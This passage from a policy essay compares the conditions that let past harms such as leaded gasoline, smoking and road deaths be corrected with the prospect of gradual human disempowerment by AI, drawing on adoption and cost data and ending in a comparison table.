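Whether that is too late depends on how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours, so measured by hours of use, adoption may have been slower than it was for personal computers. Use has grown since then. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could be too late if people began adopting AI very quickly for important tasks.

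Falling costs make that more likely. Stanford's AI Index found that between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Suppose an AI system could do the work of a clerk paid $50,000 a year, but cost $500,000 a year. If its price fell by two thirds each year, it would cost about $18,500 a year after three years. Offices would still need time to reorganize, but they could have a financial reason to do so within one term of a legislature.

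Reform can also be quick, as it was when the EPA made its steepest cut in leaded gasoline. But by then the United States had a national survey of blood lead levels, an agency with legal authority, and an already divided industry. Of these, only the agency has a reasonably close equivalent for AI, and only in some countries.

### All the conditions side by side

An asterisk marks an entry that informed people dispute. The next-to-last row adds a condition that all five corrected harms met without anyone having to think about it.

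| Condition | Work accidents | City smoke | Smoking | Road deaths | Leaded gasoline | Disempowerment by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly*: jobs are countable, but influence has no agreed measure |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Traceable cause | Yes* | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly* |
| Substitute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes* | Partly*: people, while they keep the skills |
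| Weak or divided opposition | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly*: divided over rules, not over selling more AI |
| Allies who gain from reform | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly*: unions and professions, but no equivalent of General Motors |
| Independent correcting institution | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly*: it exists now but could weaken |
| Shocking event | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Not so far |
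| Reversibility | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably early on, perhaps not later* |
| People keep the power to act as the harm grows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear* |
| Years from sufficient evidence to halving | 30 | 11 | 58 | 18 | 5 | Unknown; the evidence is not yet sufficient* |
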